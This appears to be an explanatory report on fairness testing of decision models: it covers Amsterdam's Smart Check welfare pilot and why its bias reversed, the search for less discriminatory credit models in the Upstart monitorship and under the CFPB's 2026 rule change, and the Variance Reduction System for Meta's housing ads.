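| Wrong flags as a share of the whole group (false positive share) | 13.70% | 17.68% |
| False positive rate | 25.86% | 43.88% |

Out of every 1,000 Dutch applicants, the model flagged 346, and 39.6% of those flags were wrong, which makes 137 wrong flags. Out of every 1,000 non-Dutch applicants, it flagged 530, and a third of those flags were wrong, which makes 177. The false positive share is therefore a product:

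false positive share = share flagged × share of flags that were wrong

Dutch: 0.3458 × 0.3960 = 0.137

Non-Dutch: 0.5304 × 0.3333 = 0.177

Flags on Dutch applications were more likely to be wrong, so an assessor using predictive parity would have concluded that the model was biased against Dutch applicants. The other three measures showed bias against non-Dutch applicants.

The city chose to equalise the false positive share because it was concerned about how investigations affect people who have done nothing wrong. Investigators can demand bank statements, summon applicants and visit their homes, and payments may arrive late. More than half of investigations into applications find no wrongdoing. With equal false positive shares, each group carries the same burden of needless investigations relative to its size. The city saw the share of flags that were wrong mainly as a measure of efficiency.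 Weerts (2026) explains in *Algoritmes en Discriminatie*, a study for the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights, that under Dutch law, selecting someone for a check counts as a disadvantage even if no penalty follows.

The false positive share is also easier to measure than the false positive rate, which depends on the truth about people nobody has investigated. To calculate the share, the city needed only the number of applicants and the results of investigating those the model flagged.

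The false positive share's weakness is that it divides by all applicants, including those whose applications did deserve investigation. Dividing it by the false positive rate gives the share of each group whose applications were in order, which was 53% for Dutch applicants and 40% for non-Dutch applicants. The shares that deserved investigation were therefore about 47% and 60%, and with different base rates no imperfect model could have equalised every measure. If the city had cut the non-Dutch false positive share to 13.70% and left the Dutch figures alone, the non-Dutch false positive rate would still have been 34%, compared with 26% for Dutch applicants. Among people whose applications were in order, non-Dutch applicants would still have been about 1.3 times as likely as Dutch applicants to face an investigation.

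### Reweighting the training data

To test the model outside its training data, the city ran it on applications from April 2021 to March 2022. Investigators re-examined the applications it flagged, without consequences for the applicants. The model was 30% more likely to wrongly flag people without Dutch citizenship than Dutch citizens, and almost twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as people with a Western one. It was also 14% more likely to wrongly flag men than women.

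The city tried to correct only the gaps by nationality. It used reweighting, a pre-processing method that changes how much each past case counts in training. Take an invented set of 1,000 past investigations, half of Western and half of non-Western applicants, in which officials judged 40% of the Western cases and 60% of the non-Western cases worth investigating. A common version of the method works as follows:

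1. The developer counts the cases in each combination of group and label.
2. The developer calculates how many there would be if both groups had the overall share of cases worth investigating, here 50%.
3. Dividing the second number by the first gives the weight for each case.
4. The developer retrains the model, which now pays a larger penalty for mistakes on cases with larger weights.

| | Actual cases | Cases at equal shares | Weight |
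|---|---|---|---|
| Western, worth investigating | 200 | 250 | 1.25 |
| Western, not worth investigating | 300 | 250 | 0.83 |
| Non-Western, worth investigating | 300 | 250 | 0.83 |
| Non-Western, not worth investigating | 200 | 250 | 1.25 |

Before reweighting, a model could improve its predictions by using any feature more common among non-Western applicants, even one unrelated to mistakes in an application. In the weighted data, both groups have the same share of cases worth investigating, so a feature that is only correlated with nationality no longer helps. Amsterdam's weights moved in the same four directions. The developer needs people's nationality during training, but the finished model does not use it, so everyone faces the same threshold.

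On the applications from 2021 and 2022, the retrained model wrongly flagged almost equal shares of Western and non-Western applicants. In the city's internal tests, it was also 20% more accurate than caseworkers. The city wrote in its register entry that the model treated groups more equally than existing practice did on almost all sensitive characteristics.

Other gaps remained or grew. Men still received more of the wrong flags than women. Full-time parents already had a higher false positive rate than other applicants, and the difference increased. The share of flags that were wrong had been higher for Dutch than for non-Dutch applicants from the start, and that gap also grew. This is to be expected, because moving flags from non-Dutch to Dutch applicants tends to make flags on Dutch applicants even less reliable.

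Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city informally, warned officials in a letter that the reweighted model could still discriminate against intersectional groups, such as migrant women in certain neighbourhoods.

### The live pilot

According to Lighthouse Reports, the city used the reweighted model to screen incoming applications from June to August 2023, though the register dates the pilot from April to July. The model screened nearly 1,600 applications. It was supposed to reduce the number of investigations but increased it. The applications it flagged were hardly more likely to deserve investigation than those flagged by caseworkers, and the 20% gain in accuracy had disappeared.

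The bias had changed direction. The table shows which group was more likely to get a wrong flag at each stage:

| | Caseworkers | Original model, before the pilot | Reweighted model, before the pilot | Reweighted model, live pilot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| By nationality | Dutch | Non-Dutch, by 30% | Almost equal | Dutch |
| By sex | Women | Men, by 14% | Men | Women, by 22% |

Lighthouse Reports also found that applicants with children were more likely to get a wrong flag, a comparison the city had not made.

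In late November 2023, Rutger Groot Wassink, the official in charge of social affairs, told the city council that he was stopping the pilot. The city estimated that it had spent about €500,000 on the project, plus €35,000 on advice from the consulting firm Deloitte.

### Why the bias may have reversed

The same reweighted model wrongly flagged more men before the pilot and more women during it, so reweighting alone does not explain the reversal. The city had never adjusted the weights by sex. The reversal must have come from some other difference between the two tests, such as the applicants or how staff judged the flags, or from chance.

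The threshold was probably too low, which would explain the extra investigations. Suppose a model flags half of the applications that deserve investigation and 30% of the rest. Among 1,000 past investigations, half of them justified, it flags 250 applications correctly and 150 wrongly. Among 1,000 ordinary applications, of which 10% deserve investigation, it flags 50 correctly and 270 wrongly. Smart Check did better than this in the pilot, but it was also trained on data in which suspicious cases were far too common. Lighthouse Reports considers this easy to fix by raising the threshold, but finds the reversal of the bias harder to explain.

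A change in the population may also explain the reversal. Past investigations covered people whom officials had already picked out, and a feature can mean something different in that group than among applicants in general. For example, if caseworkers had investigated people with several addresses only when something else looked wrong, the model would have learned to rate everyone with several addresses as higher risk. But the test before the pilot also used ordinary applications, so this can explain the reversal only if the applicants of summer 2023 differed from those of 2021 and early 2022. They may well have, since the earlier period fell during the pandemic.

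Unreliable labels could have made an unbiased model appear biased. A flag counted as wrong only if an employee decided that the application did not deserve investigation. Suppose the model flags 100 Dutch and 100 non-Dutch applications, and 40 in each group do not deserve investigation. If staff clear all 40 of the Dutch applicants but only 30 of the non-Dutch ones, because they are more suspicious of foreigners, the records will show more wrong flags for Dutch applicants. The model will appear biased against the Dutch even though it treated both groups equally. Unreliable labels could also have distorted the city's figures on its caseworkers.

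Finally, the pilot was small. Lighthouse Reports gives the 22% gap between women and men without a margin of error, but we can make a rough estimate. If half of 1,600 applicants were women, and the model wrongly flagged 10% of men and 12.2% of women, the 95% confidence interval would run from women being 8% less likely than men to be wrongly flagged to 61% more likely. With rates of 20% and 24.4%, it would run from 1% to 47% more likely. The gap by sex could therefore be due to chance, and uneven group sizes would make the gap by nationality even less certain.

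The city would have needed about 6,400 applications, four times as many as it processed, to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between 10% and 12.2%. At the pilot's pace, that would have taken about a year. Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, wanted to keep testing and refining the model for about 12 months. But more applications would not have helped with biased labels. To address those, the city would have needed several employees to judge the same applications without knowing the applicants' nationality, and Weerts found that public bodies don't always have the resources to repeat checks like this.

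The published figures are also limited by data protection law, which prevented the city from sharing individual records. Lighthouse Reports instead sent its tests to city staff, who ran them and returned totals. The city could not fully reproduce its own earlier results. The differences were too large to be rounding errors, but the conclusions were much the same.

### The comparison with caseworkers

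Before the pilot, Amsterdam ran the same bias test on its own staff, which organisations rarely do. Caseworkers were more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch applicants, so the original model did not simply copy their pattern of errors. Weerts cites an audit that found the opposite bias on origin at DUO, the Dutch student finance agency, where staff selected students with a non-European migration background for home visits six times as often as students of Dutch or European origin.

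The pilot removed this benchmark, because the model replaced the caseworkers' screening. According to the Pulitzer Center, a human reviewed each application alongside the model, but Lighthouse Reports found that the city could no longer compare the two. When staff check a model's flags, their decisions do not show whom they would have flagged without it. The city therefore knew that the model, like the caseworkers before it, disadvantaged women and Dutch applicants, but not whether it did so more or less than caseworkers would have with the same applicants. The city could have found out by having caseworkers screen a random half of the applications without the model.

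When the pilot ended, the caseworkers took over again. Loek Berkers, a data scientist who had worked on Smart Check, called this "a bit like no decision", because the old process was biased too. Jiahao Chen, a consultant who audits AI systems, asked why people hold AI to a higher standard than human agents, and pointed out that nobody had systematically tried to correct the caseworkers' bias. By June 2025 the city had postponed its promised report on that bias several times.

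### Failure, or a safeguard that worked

Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI* counts the project as a failure. The city had consulted academics, hired Deloitte, chosen an explainable model and corrected the bias it found, but the system was still biased and performed no better than city staff. The project can also be read as a success, since a fairness assessment exists to stop systems like this one, and this assessment did so after three months and about 1,600 applications. In the childcare benefits scandal, by comparison, false accusations continued for six years.

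Both readings are right about different parts of the assessment. The tests before the pilot did not reliably predict how the model would perform in live use, and the city had relied on them when it told the public that the model was fairer than its staff. Live monitoring caught the problem but could not identify its cause. The case for stopping did not depend on the uncertain 22%. Under Dutch law, as Weerts explains, an organisation may use a neutral-looking rule that disadvantages a group only if the rule is an effective and necessary means to a legitimate end. A model that found errors no better than caseworkers and caused more investigations would have struggled to meet that standard, whichever group it disadvantaged.

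Amsterdam's Participation Council, a 15-member committee of benefit recipients and their advocates, opposed Smart Check from the time it first heard of the plan in autumn 2021. Its objections led the city to use fewer variables and to exclude age, and *Slimme Check* (Goelzer, 2024) describes its input as valuable. In March 2022 the council called for an end to the experiment, arguing that it affected citizens' fundamental rights and was disproportionate when only about 3% of applications were fraudulent, but the city went ahead. Anke van der Vliet, a longtime member, was not surprised by the outcome. She said the council had always considered the existing process discriminatory as well, and she wanted the city to deal with living costs and the paperwork that recipients face.

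De Zwart also thought that better testing could not save the project, because he doubted that a government may use data on past behaviour to judge what its citizens will do. He suggested building an algorithm to find people who are entitled to welfare but don't apply. Amnesty International (2023) considers it almost impossible in practice to build systems like Amsterdam's without bias or discrimination, and opposes their use in social services. If Amnesty is right, a fairness assessment that passes a welfare model is what Ragnedda and Ruiu call bias laundering. But selection continues without the model, and the caseworkers' record suggests that applicants also need protection from biased selection by humans.

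Harry Bodaar, a welfare policy adviser to the city, said in March 2025 that Amsterdam would not use AI to evaluate welfare applicants again.

### Welfare models elsewhere in Europe

Most European welfare models that became controversial had been tested much less than Amsterdam's. Rotterdam told Lighthouse Reports that it had never run code to check whether its fraud model flagged vulnerable groups disproportionately. According to Global Voices' *If on welfare, better learn Dutch and be a man*, the model's inputs included the length of a person's last romantic relationship and whether they played sports, and experts judged it only slightly better than random selection. It gave higher risk scores to women, parents and people who spoke Dutch poorly, and the city eventually suspended it. The Dutch government told the Tweede Kamer, the lower house of parliament, that the town of Nissewaard had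 dropped its programme after the research institute TNO found its results inconsistent and hard to check. France's social security agency, CNAF, confirmed that it had never audited its model for bias, and campaigners have taken it to court.

Such a system can be stopped on privacy grounds as well as for failing a fairness metric. In 2020 a court in The Hague found SyRI, a national system for identifying possible welfare fraud, unlawful because it violated the right to private life. *Applied and Filtered* (2026), an audit of a public employment service, notes that there is still limited evidence on how public-sector systems behave once in use.

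Amsterdam's method of correction has not caught on in the Netherlands. Weerts interviewed 14 data professionals in and around the Dutch public sector, and none used reweighting or similar techniques. They preferred to find the cause of a disparity and address it directly, for example by collecting better data or removing a criterion that had little to do with the decision. Some organisations now check random samples of people as well as those their models flag, which shows how often the unflagged cases contain errors. The interviewees also wanted to learn from other organisations' experience, but most such cases are not made public.

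## Credit models: searching for less discriminatory alternatives

Amsterdam retrained its model once to try to correct it. Some US lenders instead train many versions of a credit model and look for one that predicts about as well as the original but refuses fewer people from a disadvantaged group. Such a version is called a less discriminatory alternative. The most detailed public account of a search concerns Upstart, an online lending platform whose model an outside monitor examined between 2020 and 2024. In July 2026 a new federal rule removed much of lenders' legal reason to search, though they still have one under housing law and some state laws.

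### From a legal test to a search

Disparate impact claims follow the same three steps in credit as in employment: disparity, business need and alternative. Relman Colfax's *Fair Lending Monitorship of Upstart Network's Lending Model* (2022), by the law firm that monitored Upstart, applies them to credit models, where the third step is to determine whether another model would meet the lender's need with a smaller disparity. *The Legal Duty to Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (2024) says the third step received little legal attention for decades because plaintiffs were badly placed to find out whether an alternative existed. Lenders, unlike applicants, can retrain their models, so they began searching for alternatives themselves before anyone sued.

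Regulators pushed lenders to search for less discriminatory models. The official commentary on Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA), used to include a warning that a practice could be illegal if a method with less disparate impact would meet the lender's need reasonably well. In 2020 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) required Upstart to research less discriminatory models as part of an agreed plan.

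### Why alternatives exist

Models with the same accuracy can make different decisions about the same people, which researchers call model multiplicity. Suppose the invented bank from the first section has 200 borderline applicants, 100 in each group, and half of each group would repay. One version of its model judges them by how long they have held their current job, and another by whether they have paid their rent on time:

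| | Time in job | Rent payments |
|---|---|---|
| Group A approved (would repay) | 60 (35) | 50 (30) |
| Group B approved (would repay) | 40 (25) | 50 (30) |
| Correct decisions out of 200 | 120 | 120 |
| Impact ratio | 0.67 | 1 |

Both versions approve 60 people who would repay and refuse 60 who would default. A developer who looks only at accuracy has no reason to prefer either, and may never notice that one refuses more people from group B.

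*What Constitutes a Less Discriminatory Algorithm?* (2024) explains that there are often many equally accurate ways to select people, some with more disparate impact than others. *The Legal Duty to Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (2024) suggests that nearly every algorithm with a disparate impact has a less discriminatory alternative. But Relman Colfax, drawing on its experience with lenders, writes in its final report on Upstart, *Fair Lending Monitorship of Upstart Network's Lending Model* (2024), that alternatives often score somewhat worse than the original, because developers have tuned the original to do well on that score. Lenders therefore usually have to decide how much worse an alternative may score.

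### Running the search

A developer can generate alternatives in several ways:

- Dropping inputs. With 20 inputs there are more than a million possible combinations, so software searches for promising ones instead of trying them all.
- Changing the training settings, such as how many successive questions a decision tree may ask about an applicant.
- Reweighting past cases, as Amsterdam did.
- Adding a disparity penalty, so that training minimises *prediction error + λ × disparity*. Setting λ to zero gives the original model, and raising it gives up more accuracy for a smaller gap.

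The developer then compares the candidates. The bank's existing model was right about 80% of applicants and had an impact ratio of 0.875. Suppose a search produces three others:

| Model | Correct predictions | Group A approved | Group B approved | Impact ratio, B to A | Impact ratio, women to men |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Existing | 80.0% | 80% | 70% | 0.88 | 0.97 |
| Fewer inputs | 79.7% | 79% | 73% | 0.92 | 0.96 |
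| Reweighted | 79.6% | 80% | 76% | 0.95 | 0.87 |
| Strong penalty | 76.0% | 80% | 79% | 0.99 | 0.95 |

The bank wants every ratio to reach 0.90. It tested the models on 2,000 people, so the existing model's accuracy has a standard error of 0.9 percentage points, and the bank decides to accept a loss in accuracy of up to that amount. The strong penalty reduces accuracy by more than that, and reweighting creates a new disparity against women, so the bank chooses the model with fewer inputs. That model makes six more mistakes than the existing one and approves 30 more people from group B and 10 fewer from group A. If the bank had insisted on equal accuracy, it would have kept the existing model.

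### The Upstart monitorship

Since 2014, Upstart has run a platform that uses machine learning to approve and price consumer loans funded by banks and investors. The model's inputs include information about applicants' education. In February 2020 the Student Borrower Protection Center, an advocacy group, reported that graduates of historically Black and Hispanic-serving institutions paid more than similar applicants from other institutions. Upstart disputed the findings. In December 2020 Upstart, the Center and the NAACP Legal Defense Fund, a civil rights group, appointed Relman Colfax as a neutral monitor. Under the agreement, published by the NAACP Legal Defense Fund (2020), Relman Colfax would examine whether the model harmed any protected group and whether alternatives existed that "maintain the Model's predictiveness". The agreement did not specify how close an alternative's predictiveness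 had to be to the original model's.

Before testing began, Upstart switched from grouping universities by their students' average admission test scores to grouping them by graduates' incomes. It also adjusted those incomes so that universities where at least 80% of students belonged to one racial group had the same average income as the rest.

Upstart gave the monitor borrower data, the model's inputs and a pricing engine, so the monitor's technical team could train and test its own versions of the model. Protecting trade secrets made this work slower than an internal test, and the public reports leave out many results, including the exact impact ratios.

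The monitor, Relman Colfax, found that Black applicants' impact ratio, compared with non-Hispanic white applicants, was below 0.90 in early 2021 and early 2022. Women's ratio was also below 1 but above 0.90. The firm explained in its second report that it did not adjust these figures for creditworthiness, so they do not prove a violation. It left out the adjustment because even a legitimate measure of creditworthiness may have a less discriminatory substitute.

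Differences in interest rates were below the monitor's threshold. The monitor also found no evidence that any single input worked as a proxy for race, though it could not test the combinations that the model creates internally.

### What the alternatives achieved

The monitor's search produced many candidates, and its report concentrates on two:

| Compared with the existing model | Model 2 | Model 4 |
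|---|---|---|
| Increase in prediction error | 4.8 points | 15.3 points |
| Impact ratios | Better for Black and Hispanic applicants | At least 0.90 for every group tested |
| Loans accepted by applicants | 3.7% more | 10.5% more |
| Expected profit for banks and investors | 3.6% less | 12.2% less |

The points are units on Upstart's confidential error scale, which covers both default and early repayment. Upstart earns a fee on each accepted loan, so either alternative would have raised its income at first while its partners earned less.

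The profit estimates probably overstate the loss because they assume that the existing model's predictions are correct. If an alternative model approves someone the existing model rates as risky, the calculation includes an expected loss even if that person would repay. In a check on past borrowers, all three models predicted too many defaults. No one knows whether the applicants Upstart refused would have repaid, and the invented bank's data had the same gap.

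A less accurate model could also hurt borrowers by approving loans they can't repay. Model 2 was as good as the existing model at identifying defaulters, so this was not a serious concern. Model 4 missed more defaulters but wrongly flagged fewer people who would repay.

Relman Colfax would probably have recommended Model 2, but Upstart replaced its existing model before the analysis was complete. Neither alternative went into use, so the figures are estimates from past applications.

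### How much accuracy to give up

A model's measured error depends partly on the loans used to test it. Upstart divides its loans into parts, trains the model on all but one part, tests it on the part left out, and repeats this until it has tested on every part. From the spread of these results, the monitor calculated that the existing model's average error had a standard error of 10 points. If Upstart repeated the exercise with similar loans, the average would move by no more than 10 points about 68% of the time. Relman Colfax argued that Upstart had accepted this uncertainty when it put the model into use, so an alternative no more than 10 points worse should be acceptable. Model 2 met this standard, but Model 4 did not.

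Upstart wanted to compare the existing model and an alternative directly on the same loans. Suppose the existing model's errors in five tests are 980, 990, 1,000, 1,010 and 1,020, and the alternative's are 5 higher each time. The existing model's average of 1,000 has a standard error of about 7, so the alternative's average of 1,005 is within the monitor's range. But the alternative's errors were higher by the same amount in every test, so it is almost certainly less accurate.

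Upstart's comparison is the better way to detect a loss of accuracy, but it doesn't show whether the loss matters to the business, which was the legal question. The monitor's range doesn't measure that well either, because it depends on the number of tests. With 15 tests instead of five, the range would have been about 5 points, and Model 2 would barely have qualified. The monitor considered 5 points too narrow, since the extra tests reuse the same loans. However, Upstart typically required an average improvement of only one point before replacing a model, so by its own standards a loss of 4.8 points was not trivial.

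The monitor had better evidence from a test on later loans. It trained two models on loans made before December 2018, one of which had a smaller disparity. On other loans from the same period, the less discriminatory model's error was 8.9 points worse. On loans from early 2019, it was only 0.4 points worse, and in two of five subsets it was better. A small advantage in accuracy during development may therefore disappear when borrowers or the economy change. The test was not fully independent, because the monitor had used data up to early 2021 to decide which inputs to drop.

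Upstart still refused to adopt the standard, arguing that the banks and investors who fund its loans are highly sensitive to accuracy. The monitorship ended in March 2024 without agreement. Relman Colfax warned that lenders who demand equal accuracy will rarely if ever adopt an alternative, so even elaborate testing could become "window-dressing".

Upstart adopted nearly all the other recommendations, including a search whenever a group's impact ratio falls below 0.90. It also developed a method called adversarial debiasing, in which a second model detects disparities in the first and feeds them back into the first model's training. Because of the cost, Upstart planned to use this method for approval gaps only when the ratio was below 0.80, and to use older methods between 0.80 and 0.90. Upstart said its approach could substantially reduce approval disparities, but the monitor did not verify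 this.

### Whether the gains last

Few public documents apply these methods to a real lender's model, so most evidence on the size of the gains comes from research datasets. Narla got mixed results on such datasets, using a correction that gave each group its own cut-off. That would very likely be unlawful for a US lender, so the results are only a rough guide to what a model search can achieve.

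A search can also select a model that looks fairer only by chance. Suppose a bank tests 100 models that all have a true impact ratio of 0.85, and each measurement has an independent random error with a standard deviation of 0.02. The best model will appear to have a ratio of about 0.90. If the bank chooses it, the apparent gain will disappear with the next applicants. To avoid this, the bank has to measure the chosen model again on people whose data wasn't used to choose it. The monitor's published results for later loans compare the two models' errors but not their impact ratios, so they don't show whether the smaller disparity would have lasted. In Amsterdam, a correction that worked on past applications did not work in live use.

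A plaintiff who knows which borrowers repaid can write a rule that approves exactly those people. The rule would be perfect on the old loans but useless for new ones, so it should not count as a less discriminatory alternative.

### Choosing a model with race in mind

To search for a less discriminatory model, a lender has to estimate applicants' race and then prefer one model partly because of its effect on racial groups. The Mortgage Bankers Association, a trade body, objects to this in a lawsuit against New Jersey's disparate impact rule, arguing that the rule pushes lenders towards race-conscious choices that federal law forbids (Romero, 2026, *Mortgage Bankers Association sues to block New Jersey's new disparate-impact rule*).

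The usual defence against a claim of disparate treatment is that the chosen model doesn't use race, so two applicants with identical files get the same decision. In *Ricci*, New Haven threw out an exam that candidates had already taken, whereas a lender normally chooses its model before the people it will affect have applied. But the lender still knows which group is likely to gain. In the bank's example, the new model approved ten fewer people from group A, and some of those it rejected might call that disparate treatment. The defence is stronger if the lender can show that the original model wasn't meaningfully more accurate, because then the lender had no good reason to keep the larger disparity.

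### The Bureau's reversal

Regulation B had recognised disparate impact since the 1970s. The CFPB's *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026), a final rule of 22 April, ended that recognition on 21 July. The regulation now states that ECOA does not provide for an "effects test", an older name for disparate impact. A neutral criterion violates the regulation only if it works as a proxy for a protected characteristic and the lender intends it to advantage or disadvantage people because of that characteristic. Because the wording covers advantages, opponents of model searches may try to use it against lenders that choose inputs to help a particular group.

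The Bureau argues that ECOA's text, on its best reading, does not authorise disparate impact claims, and is clear enough that the law's purpose is irrelevant. ECOA forbids discrimination "on the basis of" race, sex and other characteristics. The National Consumer Law Center (NCLC) points out that in *Inclusive Communities* (2015), a housing case, the Supreme Court held that an anti-discrimination law covers disparate impact if its text refers to the consequences of actions as well as motives, and if that reading fits the law's purpose. The Fair Housing Act contains such a phrase, because it forbids practices that "otherwise make unavailable" a home, but ECOA has no obvious equivalent.

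Opponents reply in the National Fair Housing Alliance's *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026) that the Supreme Court used "on the basis of" in *Griggs* when it described the effects of job requirements. This argument is weaker than it sounds because the phrase comes from the Court's opinion, not the statute it was interpreting. The law's history gives them better arguments. A Senate report on the 1976 version of ECOA cited *Griggs*, and the Federal Reserve wrote the effects test into its regulation the following year. Congress later amended ECOA several times without removing the test, and bills to limit liability to intentional discrimination failed in 1995 and 1997. A court that considers only the statute's text may give this history little weight.

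Russell Vought, the Bureau's acting director, defended the plan in a January 2026 article quoted in National Mortgage News' *CFPB sued over new rule that would weaken fair-lending laws*. He wrote that lenders should answer for how they treat people, not for "the statistical results of their policies". The complaint says the Bureau acknowledges that the changes are likely to increase credit discrimination.

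The rule also removed another option that Upstart had suggested during the monitorship, a special purpose credit programme offering lower rates to disadvantaged applicants. It now bars for-profit lenders from basing such programmes on race, colour, national origin or sex.

### Lawsuits, housing law and the states

The National Fair Housing Alliance and three other plaintiffs sued the Bureau in Washington, DC, on 27 May 2026. They did not ask the court to suspend the rule while the case proceeds, and the parties have until 12 January 2027 to file arguments, according to Consumer Finance Monitor (2026), a legal blog. The blog predicts that the case will reach the Supreme Court, where the conservative majority may well side with the Bureau. *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (Rouzer, 2026) reports that the National Urban League and an association of community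 development groups filed a second suit in Massachusetts on 29 October.

The Bureau's rule does not alter the Fair Housing Act, so the *Inclusive Communities* decision still allows disparate impact claims against mortgage lenders. That decision doesn't help people refused a car loan or a credit card, who have to rely on state law where it covers them. New Jersey's disparate-impact rule has applied since late 2025. *MBA files lawsuit to halt New Jersey's disparate-impact rules* (Lee, 2026) quotes the Mortgage Bankers Association's lawyers, who call it "the most expansive and aggressive disparate-impact regime in the nation". In September 2026, fourteen state attorneys general said in guidance that they would continue to enforce federal and state civil rights protections, including in lending (Smith, 2026, *NFHA Commends State Attorneys General for Affirming Key Antidiscrimination Protections*).

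There are early signs that some lenders are testing less. Two of the plaintiffs in Washington, BLDS, which worked on the Upstart monitorship, and the software company SolasAI, sell fairness testing. They say in their complaint that they had already lost work by May, two months before the rule took effect, because lenders were reducing or ending their use of such testing. Both firms need to show harm to sue, and the complaint's summary of their losses gives no figures. Lenders could also have moved their testing in-house. A lender that uses the same model nationwide still has a reason to measure its impact ratios, because New Jersey can hold it liable for a disparity that the Bureau now ignores.

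## Meta's housing ads: correcting delivery while the system runs

Upstart's monitor tested less discriminatory credit models on past applications, and neither of the two main candidates went into use. Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, built a correction that works on live ads. It launched the Variance Reduction System (VRS) in January 2023 under a settlement with the US Justice Department. The system was designed to measure who was seeing each housing ad and adjust the ad's chances of reaching other people. Outside researchers later found that the system narrowed racial gaps, but ads reached fewer people for the same money.

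### How neutral targeting produces a skewed audience

An advertiser on Facebook chooses who may see an ad, and Meta decides which of those people do. Each time there is space to show a user an ad, Meta runs an auction among the ads aimed at that person. Imana, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery*, give the formula that ranks them:

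total value = advertiser's bid × estimated action rate + ad quality score

The estimated action rate is Meta's prediction of how likely the person is to do what the advertiser wants, such as click on the ad. Suppose a landlord advertises a flat to every adult in a city, with a bid of 100 cents. Meta predicts that 2% of men and 1% of women will click, and the ad's quality adds 1 cent. The ad is then worth 3 cents for a male viewer and 2 cents for a female viewer. If the best rival ad is always worth 2.5 cents, the landlord's ad wins every auction for men and loses every auction for women, even though the predicted click rates differ by only one percentage point.

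Competition can skew delivery even if men and women are equally likely to click. If other advertisers bid more to reach women, the landlord's ad will win more of the auctions for men.

Ali, Sapiezynski and colleagues (2019) showed in *Discrimination through optimization* that such skews occur on Facebook. They developed a test in which researchers run paired ads with the same targeting and compare who sees them, so the targeting cannot explain a difference between the audiences. They found that an ad's content and budget both affected the skew, and that real job and housing ads reached audiences skewed by sex and race despite neutral targeting.

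Restricting what advertisers can choose does not solve this problem. After a 2019 settlement with civil rights groups, Meta limited the targeting of housing, job and credit ads. Meta has acknowledged that even without targeting by sex, age or postcode, people's interests and activity could affect which groups see an ad. Imana and colleagues also cite an audit that found demographic bias persisted, despite the settlement, in Meta's tools for finding people similar to an advertiser's existing audience.

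### The 2022 settlement

The Justice Department sued Meta in June 2022 under the Fair Housing Act, challenging its delivery algorithms as well as its targeting tools. According to the department's case summary, *United States v. Meta Platforms*, the complaint alleged discrimination based on race, colour, religion, sex, disability, family status and national origin. The court approved a settlement six days later. Meta denied wrongdoing (Reuters, 2022) but agreed to pay $115,054, the largest civil penalty the law allowed.

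Meta also agreed to stop using one of its audience-matching tools for housing ads and to build the VRS. The VRS covers only sex and estimated race or ethnicity, so it leaves out most of the characteristics in the complaint. In 2023 Meta voluntarily extended the VRS to US job and credit ads and said it would soon do the same for housing and job ads in Canada (Austin, 2023, *An Update on Our Ads Fairness Efforts*).

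### Measuring the gap

The VRS compares two ratios for each group. Both are calculated from impressions, the times an ad appears, so one person can account for many.

- The eligible ratio is the group's share of all ad impressions, from any advertiser, that people in the ad's target audience received over the previous 30 days.
- The delivery ratio is the group's share of the impressions of this particular ad.

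The settlement calls the gap between them "variance", which is different from variance in statistics:

variance = ½ × Σ |eligible ratio − delivery ratio|

The sum covers men and women for sex, and Black, Hispanic, white and other users for race. If the eligible ratios are 50% each for men and women, and 40% of the ad's impressions go to men and 60% to women, the variance is ½ × (0.1 + 0.1) = 0.1, or 10%. Meta would have to move a tenth of the impressions from women to men to match the eligible ratios. Halving the sum avoids counting each moved impression twice.

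A variance of 10% can still mean a large disparity. In this example, men receive two-thirds as many impressions as women, which would fail the four-fifths rule if it applied to ads. For small groups, the same variance can mean an even larger disparity. If Hispanic users have an eligible ratio of 10% but receive no impressions, and white users receive a share 10 percentage points above their eligible ratio, the variance is still only 10%.

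The baseline also depends on who saw ads in the past. If an ad targets equal numbers of men and women, but the women received 60% of all ad impressions in the previous month, a split of 40% men and 60% women counts as perfect. Part of that difference may reflect how much time people spend on Facebook. Ebadolahi (2025) argues in *Addressing Discrimination in Social Media Ad Delivery* that a fairness target should not depend on past delivery.

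### Adjusting the bids

While a housing ad is running, the VRS periodically measures the ad's variance and applies a multiplier to raise or lower the advertiser's bid in later auctions. In the landlord's case, multiplying the bid by 1.6 when the viewer is a woman would raise the ad's value from 2 cents to 2.6, enough to beat the rival ad at 2.5. Multiplying it by 0.7 when the viewer is a man would lower the value from 3 cents to 2.4, and the ad would lose. Either change would reduce the variance, but only the first would show the ad to more women.

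The part of the system that chooses the adjustment receives the latest variance measurement and a numerical summary of the viewer, but not the viewer's sex or race. It uses past data to predict whether a higher or lower bid would bring the ad closer to its eligible ratios. To measure variance, Meta uses self-reported sex and estimates race from surname and address. It also adds random noise to the counts so that nobody can work out an individual's estimated race. Advertisers do not see the adjustments or their effect on costs.

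### The targets and the reviewer

The Justice Department and Meta agreed on what share of housing ads had to stay within a variance of 10%, and within a stricter limit of 5%. The targets differed for ads with at least 300 impressions and ads with more than 1,000. The consulting firm Guidehouse checked the results every four months. The table combines Guidehouse's *VRS Compliance Metrics Verification* (2024), published in June, with Guidehouse's October 2024 report of the same name:

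| Share of housing ads within the limit | Target | January–April 2024 | May–August 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **At least 300 impressions** | | | |
| Sex, 10% limit | 90.2% | 94.2% | 93.7% |
| Sex, 5% limit | 78.3% | 84.2% | 86.3% |
| Race, 10% limit | 80.1% | 81.4% | 83.8% |
| Race, 5% limit | 56.8% | 59.5% | 64.0% |
| **More than 1,000 impressions** | | | |
| Sex, 10% limit | 91.7% | 95.5% | 95.1% |
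| Sex, 5% limit | 84.5% | 87.5% | 89.0% |
| Race, 10% limit | 81.0% | 82.9% | 85.5% |
| Race, 5% limit | 61.0% | 64.3% | 68.8% |

Meta met every target in both periods. Guidehouse recalculated the variance of each ad and got the same results, but it used totals supplied by Meta. It had no data on individual users, so it created an artificial dataset to test Meta's method. Imana and colleagues point out that Meta proposed and paid Guidehouse, although the Justice Department had to consent to the choice. Guidehouse ran no test ads and received no information about costs, so it could do little to check whether Meta's totals were accurate or how much the correction cost advertisers.

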